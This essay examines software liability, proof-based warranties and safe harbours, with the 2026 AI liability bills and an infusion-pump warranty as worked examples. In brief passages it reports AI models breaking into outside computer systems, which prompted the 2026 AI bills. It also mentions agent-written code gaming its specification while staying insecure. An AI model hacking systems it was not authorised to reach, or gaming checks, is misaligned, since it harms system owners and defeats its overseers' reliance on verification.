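Fixing the worst bugs first is normal and usually sensible. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic who formerly worked at the US National Security Agency, told ProPublica that an attacker can now combine four low-severity flaws into a serious one, so the bugs left for later may be riskier than they look. Microsoft replied that it has long considered such combinations.

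Former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft treated fixing security holes as a cost and new products as a source of profit. Microsoft says security is its top priority. ProPublica had earlier reported that a Microsoft engineer, Andrew Harris, found a flaw in 2016 and repeatedly urged the company to address it. Microsoft rebuffed him, and Russian hackers later used the flaw in the SolarWinds attack, which was discovered in 2020.

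Both episodes support the view that vendors underinvest when customers bear most of the loss, but they are weaker evidence that liability would produce proofs. Harris had already found the flaw without a proof, and a vendor that feared a lawsuit could have listened to him. The SharePoint team needed engineers to write and test patches. Proofs become attractive only if bugs keep arriving in such large numbers that removing a whole class of them once costs less than fixing them one by one, month after month.

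### The political push of 2026

In autumn 2026, politicians in the United States and Europe applied the incentive argument to AI developers, though not to software makers in general. They did so after AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models broke into outside computer systems.

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing law for AI liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts are unsure whether the developer or the business using the model would have to pay. Disclaimers, damage caps and the economic loss rule already defeat many claims over ordinary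 software. If existing law does not make developers pay, it gives them little incentive to verify.

Several members of Congress would change the law:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let individuals and attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, lists the possible claims as defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability.
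- In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages that also includes liability for AI developers. A later alert from Barnes & Thornburg noted that she had not formally introduced it.
- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the two had introduced the bill, which covers criminal as well as civil liability.
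- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make suing easier for third parties, the people whom contract law leaves out.

All four were still proposals in mid-October. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a Senate hearing on 30 September at which Hawley argued that AI agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Hawley's fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst were more worried about falling behind China.

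The AI LEAD Act is the purest example of the incentive argument. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it doesn't require any particular development steps, and the prospect of paying for harm is supposed to make developers design safely. A company could respond with proofs or anything else that reduced its expected liability costs.

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. When the European Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members again asked for liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that if a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The debate led to no new proposal from the Commission,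 but a separate EU directive on defective products does cover software.

### Whether liability would buy proofs

Intel's experience is the best evidence for a version of Berry's claim. In 1994 users discovered that its Pentium chip divided some numbers incorrectly. Abramson and Pike put the cost of replacing the chips at about half a billion dollars, and note that Intel and other chip makers afterwards hired formal methods experts to work alongside their testers. Intel changed its practice without a court order, because the defect had cost it money. Liability could impose the same kind of cost on a software vendor, but only if the vendor actually pays and a proof is the best way to avoid paying.

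An example with invented figures shows how much depends on those two conditions. Defects in a vendor's program cost its customers an average of $1 million a year. Extra testing would cost $150,000 a year and halve the losses. A proof would cut them by 80%, and the remaining losses would come from errors in what the proof assumes. The table gives the vendor's total yearly cost, which is what it spends on the precaution plus what customers recover from it.

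| Precaution | Customers recover all their losses | Customers recover a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra testing | $650,000 | $200,000 |
| Proof costing $600,000 a year | $800,000 | $620,000 |
| Proof costing $200,000 a year | $400,000 | $220,000 |

The vendor chooses to prove its software correct only if it is liable for enough of its customers' losses and the proof is cheap enough. Under full liability, it chooses testing unless the proof costs less than $450,000. If customers recover only a tenth of their losses, the vendor neither tests nor proves the software, even when a proof costs $200,000 and would save customers $800,000 a year. At that price, the proof is the vendor's cheapest option only when customers recover more than a quarter of their losses.

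The share that customers recover depends on more than the liability rule. Victims must show what caused the harm, and the vendor often holds the evidence. A vendor may also shift the cost to someone else. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for the most powerful AI systems, objects that the developers of these systems use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the underlying model. Such a company cannot buy a proof of a system it does not control, so it can only insure, raise its prices or stop selling.

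Insurance could weaken or strengthen a vendor's incentive to verify. If an insurer charges the vendor in the example $1.1 million a year whether or not it verifies, the vendor gains nothing from a proof and will try to recover the premium from its customers. If the insurer instead charges $220,000 for the verified program, the savings more than cover the $200,000 cost of the proof. Berry pointed out that appliance makers have independent bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories test their products to help determine the cost of their liability insurance. A software insurer would need a similar way to judge proofs, including whether the specification covers the losses that customers suffer. It would also have few past claims against verified programs on which to base a discount.

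The type of liability also matters. Under negligence, a vendor is not liable if it took reasonable care, so it will do whatever persuades a court that it did. Berry described a manufacturer's best defence as records showing that it had followed the approved procedures. He also knew that many programmers regarded the existing certification schemes for software quality as pointless process and that some subverted them. He expected the threat of lawsuits and dismissals to make programmers take the rules seriously, but it could equally make them keep better records of the same pointless work. Proofs reduce this problem somewhat, because a proof checker rejects invalid ones, but a vendor could still prove a trivial property and file the certificate.

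Negligence also gives vendors a reason not to look for flaws. Courts consider whether a company knew of a problem, so a list of several hundred unpatched bugs could be strong evidence against it, and a vendor might decide not to run the tool that would produce one. Strict liability largely removes that incentive, because the vendor owes compensation whether it knew or not. It also avoids the formal methods dilemma, since courts don't have to decide whether a careful engineer would have written a proof. The vendor compares costs, as in the table. However, a vendor may withdraw a useful product if it cannot afford the remaining risks, and small makers would probably do so first.

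Finally, the harm has to come from something engineers can specify. That is true of many ordinary defects, such as a program reading past the end of its data. It is mostly not true of the AI agents that the 2026 bills concern, because nobody can yet write a mathematical definition of "does not hack" that covers everything a model might do. Engineers can more easily specify the software around the model, for example with a rule that an agent cannot open a network connection without a valid permission. If the bills lead to any proofs, they will probably be about this surrounding software.

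## The case for warranties that rest on proofs

Berry wanted the law to make software companies guarantee their programs, and expected them to start verifying them as a result. A maker that has already proved something about its program can also guarantee it voluntarily, because the guarantee should cost it little. Buyers have a reason to believe the guarantee, because a maker without a proof would lose money on the same offer.

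Robert Dewar, who ran the verification tools company AdaCore, made an early version of this argument in Military Embedded Systems' *Software warranties* (2009). He had once testified for Honeywell that an operating system full of bugs was normal for the industry. The judge ruled against Honeywell, and by 2009 Dewar thought the judge had been right. He argued that engineers knew how to write very reliable software, so warranties were practical, and he pointed to Praxis, a British company that used mathematical specifications and fixed any bugs free of charge. People laughed when Rod Chapman of Praxis suggested at a meeting that other companies do the same.

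Cost was an obvious objection at the time. It is weaker now that AI is "eliminating the cost of writing proofs", as Graciolli and Amin put it in *You Don't Know Jack About Formal Verification*.

### A warranty for the infusion pump

A finished proof supplies most of what a warranty needs. The specification becomes the promise, the proof's assumptions become the exclusions, and the checked proof becomes the evidence. For the infusion pump, whose software must never order more than 10 units in any hour, a maker's first draft might read:

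1. For three years after delivery, version 4.2 of this pump's software will never order more than 10 units of drug in any 60 minutes in a row, whatever keys anyone presses.
2. If it does, we will pay the hospital's resulting losses, up to $50,000 for each pump. This limit does not apply to a patient's claim for injury.
3. We promise nothing about software that someone else has altered, a processor that departs from its published manual, a sensor that misreads the syringe, or a dose of 10 units or less that was wrong for the patient.
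4. We have lodged the specification, the compiled program and the proof with an independent laboratory. Anyone may run the proof checker on them.
5. If the pump's record shows an order for more than 10 units in 60 minutes, we will pay unless we can show that something in clause 3 caused it.
6. If these words and the mathematical specification disagree, these words decide.

A maker that had only tested its software could hardly write "never" or "whatever keys anyone presses". The clause says "order" instead of "deliver" because the proof covers the software's commands, not the drug that reaches the vein.

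The warranty includes a version number because a proof or a review covers one particular program. In November 2025 attackers took more than $128 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as programs on a blockchain. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, pointed out that their firm had audited earlier versions of the code, which did not yet contain the flaw. A pump maker would likewise have to rerun its proof for each update, or the warranty would lapse when a hospital installed the new version.

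Under Clause 4, the hospital does not have to rely on the maker's word. Researchers already publish proofs that others can check. The supplementary package for *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), for example, contains the proofs and instructions for checking them independently. The same check works when an AI agent writes the program. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), the verification tool determines whether security software written by an agent meets its specification.

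Clause 6 makes the maker pay if an engineer typed the wrong limit into the specification.

The hospital's lawyer should object to clause 3. If the proof checker accepts the proof and the warranty excludes every assumption behind it, the promise can fail only if the checker accepted a bad proof, which is very unlikely, or if the formula does not match the words. The maker would hardly ever pay, and the hospital would still carry most of the remaining risk.

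A fairer draft would divide the assumptions by who controls them. The maker chose the processor and the sensor and can demand warranties from their suppliers, so it should answer for both. The hospital controls who alters the software and what dose a doctor prescribes. The warranty would then cover failures that the proof does not rule out, and the maker would have to estimate how often they will happen.

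### Why a warranty can show which maker has a proof

Suppose two makers each have 10,000 customers. A failure costs a customer $50,000. Without a proof, the chance of a failure is 2% a year, so a maker that promises to cover the loss should expect to pay

0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 a year for each customer.

The other maker spends $400,000 on a proof, which cuts the chance to 0.2%. Its expected payout is then $100 per customer, and the proof adds $40 per customer if the maker recovers its full cost in one year. The promise therefore costs this maker $140 per customer, compared with $1,000 for the maker without a proof.

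If both makers charged $300 extra for a warranty, the verified maker would gain $160 on each customer and the unverified one would lose $700. The unverified maker would need to charge at least $1,000 to break even, and a buyer gains nothing by paying $1,000 to avoid an average loss of $1,000. So only the verified maker can profitably offer the warranty, and buyers can tell the two apart without reading a proof. The warranty also makes the proof worth paying for, because the verified maker can charge extra for the warranty.

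The maker needs enough customers to share the cost of the proof. With 200 customers, the proof alone would cost $2,000 per customer. In this example, the verified maker has the advantage only with at least 445 customers.

*Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) develops a more general version for companies that sell security products. In its model, the buyer sees the price and the share of the loss that the vendor will cover, but not how much the vendor spent on security. Without warranties, the market becomes a market for lemons. If a vendor offers a warranty, the buyer can use the price and the coverage to estimate the chance of a loss. A vendor that charges $300 a year and covers half of a $50,000 loss presumably expects to pay out no more than $300 a year, which puts the annual chance of a loss at 1.2% or less.

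The buyer can learn more by asking for quotes at two levels of cover. Raising the cover from 50% to 60% of the loss adds $5,000 of cover, for which the verified maker in the example would charge about $10 and the unverified maker about $100. Woods and Simpson considered this perhaps the most powerful of their inferences, because the buyer doesn't need to know anything about the vendor's technology. These prices cover only the expected loss. Real vendors also charge for carrying risk, and for the possibility that customers with a warranty will take less care.

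### Caps, shared defects and unreadable promises

The signal depends on the maker having a lot to lose. If the warranty caps what the maker pays, a maker of unverified software can afford to offer it too.

| Most the maker pays per customer | Yearly cost without a proof | Yearly cost with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $140 |
| $10,000 | $200 | $60 |
| $2,000 | $40 | $44 |

With a cap of $2,000, the warranty costs the careful maker more than the careless one, because the proof costs more than it saves in payouts. The two costs are equal at a cap of about $2,200. A maker that wants to show its quality therefore has to accept fairly large potential payouts.

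A defect that every copy shares has a similar effect, since a maker cannot pay out more than it owns. If one defect struck all 10,000 customers, a maker with $30 million could pay them only $3,000 each. An unverified maker with a 2% chance of such a defect each year would therefore expect to pay $60 a year per customer, against $46 for the verified maker, including the cost of the proof. Both could profitably offer the warranty for $100, so a buyer could not tell which had the proof.

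Insurance would restore part of the difference if premiums reflected each maker's risk. Woods and Moore (2020), in *Cyber Warranties*, found that insurers backed some security companies' warranties, but did not study the prices.

Buyers also have to understand what the maker is promising. A rival pump might come with a guarantee that its software is "mathematically proven" never to run the motor backwards. The promise may be true, and the cap may be just as high, but it does nothing to prevent an overdose. It also costs the rival almost nothing, so the hospital can't infer from it how safe the pump is. The hospital can judge a promise about units of drug for itself, but it would have to pay an expert to judge one about "memory safety" or some other technical property. Even experts can miss a weak specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* warns of specification gaming, in which code satisfies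 the checks and is still insecure.

A trade body could reduce the problem by publishing standard promises for each kind of product. Hospitals would then compare prices and caps for the same promise. Woods and Moore suggested something similar for security warranties, but noted that standard terms would fit new and varied products poorly.

### Le Métayer's function for deciding who pays

Even a clear promise leaves room for argument about what went wrong, especially when several companies built the product. *Liability Issues in Software Engineering* (Le Métayer and colleagues, 2011) describes how lawyers and computer scientists used formal methods to settle that argument in advance. They mathematically defined who is liable if the system fails, rather than trying to prove that it works.

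Their example is a mobile phone that signs documents. A shop sends the phone's owner an order. The phone displays it, the owner agrees and types a PIN, and a smart card in the phone checks the PIN and produces a signature. One company makes the signature application, another makes the smart card, and the phone company provides the screen, the keyboard and the operating system, which carries every message between the parts.

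The companies want to agree who pays if the owner complains. The owner has a contract only with the phone company, so it compensates the owner first and then tries to recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. The three companies agree on a rule, which Le Métayer and colleagues write as a function:

Liability(claim, trace, stamp) = the set of companies that must pay.

The claim is the owner's complaint. The trace is a simplified system log that lists each message with its sender, receiver and content. The stamp is a unique number that the shop puts on each document, so that the function uses only messages about the disputed document. The function first checks whether the trace supports the complaint. If it does not, the function returns the empty set and nobody pays.

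| Owner's claim, if the trace supports it | What else the trace shows | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| "The phone showed me a different document" | the application passed on something other than what the shop sent | application maker |
| | anything else | phone company |
| "The phone never showed me any document" | the smart card approved a signature without the right PIN | smart card maker |
| | anything else | phone company |

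Suppose the shop holds a signed order for ten printers, but the phone's owner says the screen showed an order for one. The trace records that the application received an order for ten from the shop, sent an order for one to the screen, and then returned a signed order for ten. The claim is valid because the owner saw a different order from the one the shop got back. The application's maker pays because the application changed the order before sending it to the screen.

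Now suppose the shop did send an order for one printer and the application displayed it correctly, but the order read "ten" when it came back from the screen for signing. The claim is still valid, but the application passed on exactly what the shop sent, so the phone company pays. That seems fair if the operating system corrupted the message. But the phone company would also pay if the application had changed the number on the way back, because the agreed rule depends only on what the application sent to the screen. Anyone who reads the function closely can find and close this gap before signing the contract, whereas in ordinary legal prose it might go unnoticed until the first dispute.

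To support a claim that the phone never showed any document, the trace must show that the application told the shop the owner had signed, even though no document with that stamp ever reached the screen. If the card issued the signature without receiving the correct PIN, the card maker pays. If someone entered the correct PIN, the phone company pays.

Le Métayer and colleagues accept that the default rule is a business decision, and that the phone company might agree to it in exchange for a large share of the revenue. Stating the terms mathematically can make them precise, but it cannot show that they are fair.

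The method needs far less than a full proof. The companies only have to define the claims and errors they care about, and they can stop after any of several steps. The steps are to write careful rules in ordinary language, turn the rules into a function, make sure the system logs what the function needs, build a program that analyses the logs, and prove that program correct.

Such an agreement can divide costs between the three companies, but courts will not let it take away an injured outsider's right to sue. Under French and other European law, which the group mainly considered, a clause that restricted the evidence a consumer could use would probably fail too.

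A company might also be reluctant to accept a log that another party to the dispute kept on its own device. Members of the group later worked out conditions under which a set of logs gives the same answer as the real sequence of events, as long as any tampering stays within the threats they modelled.

The pump warranty's main gap is that it doesn't say how to decide whether clause 3 applies, and the same approach would fill it. A function could return the pump maker if the log shows more than 10 units ordered in any hour. It could return the sensor supplier if the orders stayed under the limit but the recorded syringe width differed from that of the syringe on the pump. If the pump worked properly and a nurse entered the wrong dose, it would return nobody. The dose record should come from a separate counter on the motor, because a bug that made the software lose track of the dose could also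 corrupt the software's log.

### Guarantees that companies have given

Praxis came closest to a warranty based on formal verification. Its method, Correctness by Construction, began with meetings where everyone with a stake in the system discussed what it should do. Engineers then wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical language, and the program in Spark, a programming language designed so that tools could check the code against its specification.

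Ross (2005), writing in *IEEE Spectrum*, describes the method's use for Mondex, a company that made electronic cash cards. Praxis built the system that issued digital certificates for the cards, a program of about 100,000 lines. The specification took nearly a year. The contract required Praxis to fix for free any deviation from the specification that appeared in the first year of operation. Four appeared, of which three took no more than a few hours each to correct and the fourth took two days.

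*Enforcing good software process* (Chapman, 2003) reports that Praxis also gave warranties on part of London's air-traffic management system and on SHOLIS, which advised ships' crews whether a helicopter could land safely. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical-device software, reports that engineers on a naval landing system of this kind completed about 9,000 proofs about its code and found proof more efficient than testing at catching faults. Praxis's quality varied more than Mondex alone would suggest. *Recent results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (Chapman, 2005) gives a rate of 0.75 defects per 1,000 lines for the air-traffic system, or about 150 defects in total, compared with 0.04 per 1,000 for Mondex.

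These contracts show that a careful company can warrant that its software meets its specification. They are weaker evidence for warranties that pay for harm, because Praxis promised repairs, not compensation. Its four repairs for Mondex took a few days of work, while a forged batch of cash cards might have cost its client far more. Praxis also charged up to 50% more than the standard daily rate. Its clients helped write the specifications, so they knew what the promise meant, whereas a hospital buying a finished pump would not.

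Security companies have offered warranties, though not ones based on proofs. In 2014 WhiteHat Security offered to refund customers who were breached and to pay up to $250,000 of their costs. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) lists warranties from 14 vendors, with caps between $50,000 and $5 million. Many have further limits, such as $1,000 per computer.

Each warranty covers a narrow set of losses tied to the product. AsTech, which audits code, covered only losses from vulnerabilities that were publicly known at the time of the audit. Rubrik, which sells backups, covered ransoms paid to unlock data but not ransoms paid to keep stolen data private. CrowdStrike's $1 million warranty, announced in 2018, covered breaches, so it may not have covered Delta's losses, which came from the security product itself.

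Woods and Moore read the terms of 15 warranties and found that two-thirds promised only to repair or replace the product. None covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties. One vendor required customers to give up the ability to change the product's settings. Woods and Moore concluded that most of these warranties transferred too little risk to fix the market, but that the warranties discouraged vendors from exaggerating what their products could do.

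There is some evidence that better vendors offer warranties. Woods compared about 13,600 buyer ratings of 31 products that protect individual computers. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of 5, and the rest averaged 4.46. The difference fits the theory that warranties signal quality, but the ratings also reflect other factors, such as customer service, and buyers often cannot tell how well a security product works even after installing it. Woods found no security warranties on non-security software.

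Cryptocurrency has the clearest record of payouts. Many cryptocurrency services run on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money automatically. Companies check these programs before launch, and some also sell cover against theft. In March 2023 a hacker took $197 million from one such service, Euler Finance. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reported that Sherlock, which had audited the code and missed the flaw, agreed to pay $4.5 million. The cover could have reached $7 million, but a clause limited it based on the size of the fund that backed it.

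Nexus Mutual, whose members pool money to cover one another, paid about $2.4 million to Euler's users. It also paid Sherlock $1 million, after rejecting an earlier claim that did not account for a $500,000 deductible (Nexus Mutual, *Euler Finance Exploit*). Euler later reimbursed its users, and most of them returned the mutual's payments.

These payments covered a small part of the loss, and Sherlock's was based on an audit, in which reviewers look for flaws, not on a proof. Its current product, Sherlock Shield, costs extra, covers up to $500,000 and does not guarantee payment. Code gets more cover if the audit found fewer serious flaws. The "formal verification pipeline" that Sherlock advertises is a process for reviewing claims and does not involve mathematical proof.

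CertiK, which sells formal verification, ran a separate reimbursement scheme called CertiKShield. Crowdfund Insider's *CertiK Unveils Membership-Based Plan CertiKShield To Provide Reimbursements* explains that members bought protection from a pool funded by other members. Under the terms described in ShibaSwap's *CertiK Shield*, cover for that exchange's users lasted about 21 days, applied only to addresses the member had named, and came to 130 times the fee. Renewing it all year would have cost about 13% of the sum covered. By Woods and Simpson's reasoning, a price that high does little to reassure a buyer about the code.

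Quantstamp, another auditor, once offered warranties on contracts it had recently audited. After finding that customers wanted something more formal, it set up a regulated insurer backed by the insurance companies Sompo and Munich Re, according to Quantstamp's *Chainproof Launches as the World's First Regulated Smart Contract Insurance Provider*.

Even a perfect proof of a smart contract would not have prevented the largest recent losses. Quantstamp reports that thieves took $6.5 billion in October 2026, almost all of it from the wallets of the exchange Binance. In September, thieves mostly attacked the systems that approve transactions. The biggest recent payouts in Nexus Mutual's *Claims paid*, about $4.6 million and $1.6 million in October 2026, went to holders of a digital currency that had lost its fixed value against the dollar. A warranty on the code would not normally have covered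 any of these losses.

No vendor is publicly known to have promised, in 2025 or 2026, to pay if a property it had proved turned out to be false, though such a promise could exist in a private contract. Certora, one of the best-known companies in the field, publishes reports on the smart contracts it verifies, including one that lists 44 security findings in a single library. After Balancer lost $128 million, Certora helped recover some of the money, and crypto.news (2025) reported a plan to return recovered tokens to users of the pools they came from. That money came from the recovery effort, not from a guarantee.

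The auditing firm Least Authority does not make large claims for its own use of formal methods. *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (Least Authority, November 2026) argues that a proof about a simplified model often does not carry over to the program that customers run. Clients also frequently lack a precise specification, their code keeps changing, and an audit lasts only a few weeks. The firm therefore uses proof tools mainly to find bugs and to decide where its reviewers should look.

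## The case for limiting the liability of vendors who verify

Warranties are voluntary, and vendors with the worst software have the most reason not to offer one. A legislature could instead make every vendor pay for the harm its defects cause, but reduce what a vendor owes if it meets a high standard. People who favour this compromise accept that liability gives vendors a reason to be careful, but they worry that unpredictable lawsuits would drive careful vendors out of the market along with careless ones.

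The Biden administration adopted the compromise in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* reprints the main paragraph, in which the administration promised to work with Congress on a liability law. The law would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and would include "an adaptable safe harbor framework" for companies that develop and maintain their products securely. The administration planned to base the safe harbor on existing good practice, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to update it as new tools appeared. The strategy did not specify how secure a program had to be.

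### How buggy is too buggy?

In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), the law lecturer Jim Dempsey tried to fill that gap. He observed that warranty law, negligence, product liability and certification all lead to the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" He proposed treating defects differently according to how easily the vendor could have avoided them.

Dempsey proposes prohibiting vendors from shipping certain defects. He took the idea from building codes and car safety rules, which set requirements for the finished product, such as the temperature that brake fluid must withstand. A vendor whose program contained a prohibited defect would be liable automatically, however carefully it had worked. Candidates include default passwords and many of the weaknesses on the list that the MITRE Corporation keeps for the US government. One of these is path traversal, in which an attacker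 adds a few characters to a file name to reach files that the program should keep private.

For other flaws, which a vendor could not reasonably have caught, the vendor would escape liability by showing that it had followed an approved development process. A government agency could assemble that process from existing guides, including the frameworks from NIST and Microsoft. Dempsey limited this defense to hard-to-find flaws because a company can follow every recommended practice and still ship a dangerous product.

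Courts would judge defects between these extremes under the test for defective products, which is whether the vendor could and should have chosen a safer design. Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, thought courts could manage this. A restaurant poisoning may involve suppliers, cooks and refrigerators, and courts still work out who should pay.

Under Dempsey's proposal, if an attacker hacked a hospital's booking system by typing in the factory password, the vendor would pay. If a foreign intelligence service had spent months combining several obscure flaws and the vendor had followed the approved process, the hospital would bear the loss. If the attacker used a flaw that better testing would probably have caught, a jury would decide after hearing from experts. Dempsey would also take the hospital's own mistakes into account, and would allow a claim only if somebody had exploited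 the flaw and caused real damage.

Resilient Cyber's *Software* reports an objection to the list of forbidden defects from Jeff Williams, who helped create a well-known list of web security risks. He said that every type of vulnerability has instances that range "from completely obvious to insanely complex". Automatic liability for a type of vulnerability would therefore make some vendors liable for mistakes that almost nobody would have spotted.

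*The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (Dempsey 2025) offers a version that meets much of this objection. A vendor selling to the government would be liable for a common weakness if an available technique would have eliminated it. The vendor's liability would depend little on how well hidden the particular flaw was, because the vendor could have ruled out the whole class. Dempsey's main example is memory errors, which programming languages such as Rust prevent. Android 13 included 1.5 million lines of Rust with no memory-safety problems. A proof that a program has no memory errors is a technique of the same kind, but Dempsey did not require proofs.

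### What became of the 2023 plan

Congress did not pass the law. In January 2025 President Biden ordered companies selling software to the government to submit evidence that they had followed the required development practices. President Trump revoked much of that order in June 2025. The White House complained in a fact sheet that Biden's order had favoured "compliance checklists over genuine security investments" (quoted in Musser, *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, 2025).

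The Trump administration published its own cyber strategy on 6 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026), promises to reduce compliance burdens and "address liability". *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, counts the part on regulation among the clearest departures from Biden's strategy. The liability wording is vague, but alongside a promise of lighter regulation it more plausibly means less exposure for companies than more.

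As of December 2026, the United States has neither the general software liability law that Biden wanted nor the safe harbour that was to go with it. A safe harbour alone would have changed few vendors' behaviour, because a vendor that can disclaim nearly all liability by contract has little need for protection from lawsuits.

Since 2018, Ohio has had a narrower safe harbour that covers data-breach lawsuits and relies mainly on NIST standards. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi criticises the hope that such standards could give courts a quick test of reasonable care. As Musser summarises the argument, NIST's documents are non-binding frameworks for weighing risks, so it is hard to tell whether a company has complied.

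### The bill after a vendor loses

A safe harbour lets a vendor avoid liability by meeting a standard, but it doesn't limit what the vendor owes if it falls short. Musser thinks reformers have neglected the need for such a limit. Some vendors will miss any standard strict enough to improve anything. A vendor that narrowly misses the standard could owe more than the company is worth, because one defect can affect all its customers at once.

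Musser considered several limits besides the compulsory class action he preferred. Lawmakers could begin with medical devices and self-driving cars, whose software can injure people but is less likely to harm many at once. They could forbid class actions, but then few individuals would sue, since each has lost too little to justify the expense. Or they could restrict who may claim.

In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, Musser developed the last option. Developers would owe a duty to their customers and to a few others close to the contract, such as a known group for whose benefit a client ordered the program. Outsiders who lost only money would have no claim. Musser's model is professional malpractice, one of the few areas where a client can sue in tort for purely financial loss despite having a contract. The usual reasons for this exception are that professionals promise careful effort,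 not results, and that clients cannot judge the work for themselves. Both reasons apply to ordinary software but are weaker where the vendor offers a proof that the customer can check. Malpractice rules would then matter mainly for what the proof does not cover, such as whether the engineers asked the right people what the program should do.

He also objected to the usual way of limiting liability, which is to cover only flaws that attackers exploit. In the 2017 NotPetya attack, hackers working for Russia hid malicious code in accounting software from the Ukrainian company Linkos Group. The attack caused roughly $10 billion in losses, about as much as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Under most proposals, Linkos could be liable even though it could hardly have stopped such an opponent, while CrowdStrike would not be, because no attacker was involved.

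A patch deadline could also encourage bad repairs. Under the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's proposal, a vendor met its duty only if it released a patch within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. Musser points out that a vendor near the deadline would have reason to rush out a patch even if it was likely to harm customers more than hackers would. The deadline would be even harder to meet for a vendor that had to redo a proof before each release.

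### Making a proof the condition

None of these proposals makes a proof the condition of protection. Dempsey and the Biden administration would reward good process. The Solarium Commission would protect a vendor that patches promptly. Musser would limit who can sue and how much they can collect. Lipner's *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024) opposes tort liability for insecure software and proposes that vendors be open about their processes instead. The argument for rewarding proofs therefore extends these proposals.

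The case starts from weaknesses in process standards. A company that follows a recommended process has shown only that it took the listed steps. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, want a safe harbour to spare companies long expert disputes over what counts as reasonable care. They also want to know whether its requirements make software more secure, but there is little good data on which practices improve code. A proof helps with both problems. A checker accepts or rejects it before anyone is hurt, and the theorem states which failures it excludes.

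The harder problem is deciding which lawsuits the proof should protect the vendor from. If the protection covers only the failures the proof rules out, the vendor gains little, because those failures should almost never happen. If it covers every failure of the program, the vendor also escapes liability for failures the proof did nothing to prevent.

Narrow protection still has some value. Suppose a patient dies while attached to the infusion pump, and the family's lawyer alleges that a bug made the software command too large a dose. If the maker had a valid proof that the software could not do this, a court could dismiss that allegation early, without hearing experts from both sides. The maker would save legal costs, and the family could turn to more likely causes.

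### Three strengths of protection

Bambauer and Teplinsky note that lawmakers could choose absolute immunity, a presumption that a claimant can rebut, or protection that grows with the confidence that compliance gives. Lawmakers could also cap damages. The effect of each option on the pump maker depends on the underlying liability rule. Suppose a statute requires a maker to compensate anyone injured by a defect in its software unless it can show that it took reasonable care. The pump maker has proved that its software never orders more than 10 units in any hour, and each injured patient has lost $2 million.

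With a presumption of due care, the court assumes that the maker was careful, and the patient must produce evidence that it was not. With a cap, the ordinary rule applies, but the maker pays at most $5 million for any one defect. With full immunity, nobody can sue the maker over its software. None of the pump's failures involves a hacker, so Dempsey's proposal would not cover them. The example ignores the federal rules that already block some claims over medical devices.

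| Failure | Harm | Presumption of due care | Cap of $5 million | Full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic overflow | none, because the proof rules it out | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Dose limit typed as 100 instead of 10 | 20 patients, $40 million | probably $40 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Sensor misreads the syringe | one patient, $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
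| Faint decimal point on the screen | one patient, $2 million | up to $2 million if the patient shows carelessness | up to $2 million unless the maker shows care | nothing |

The designs differ most when the dose limit is wrong. Suppose that over a few months 20 nurses enter doses that a limit of 10 would have blocked. The patients' lawyers would compare the clinicians' request with the specification, and the maker would struggle to explain why nobody noticed the extra zero. That would probably rebut the presumption. Each patient would receive $250,000 under the cap and nothing under immunity, although the maker's mistake caused the harm and the proof did not address that mistake.

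A patient harmed by a faulty sensor could sue under ordinary product liability law, since the sensor is a broken part and a statute about software would not interfere. But full immunity would give the maker a reason to blame its own program. If the maker persuaded a court that the real defect was the software's failure to detect an implausible reading, it would owe nothing.

In a claim over the faint decimal point, the patient would ask whether the maker had tested the screen with nurses in a dimly lit ward. A proof about dose limits is not evidence of such testing, so a presumption should not cover this issue. A jury might also put part of the blame on the hospital, which would reduce the maker's share.

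If an overflow still happened because the engineers had modelled the machine wrongly or the checker had a bug, a sensible statute would withdraw the protection, since the maker earned it by proving a property that the real pump lacked.

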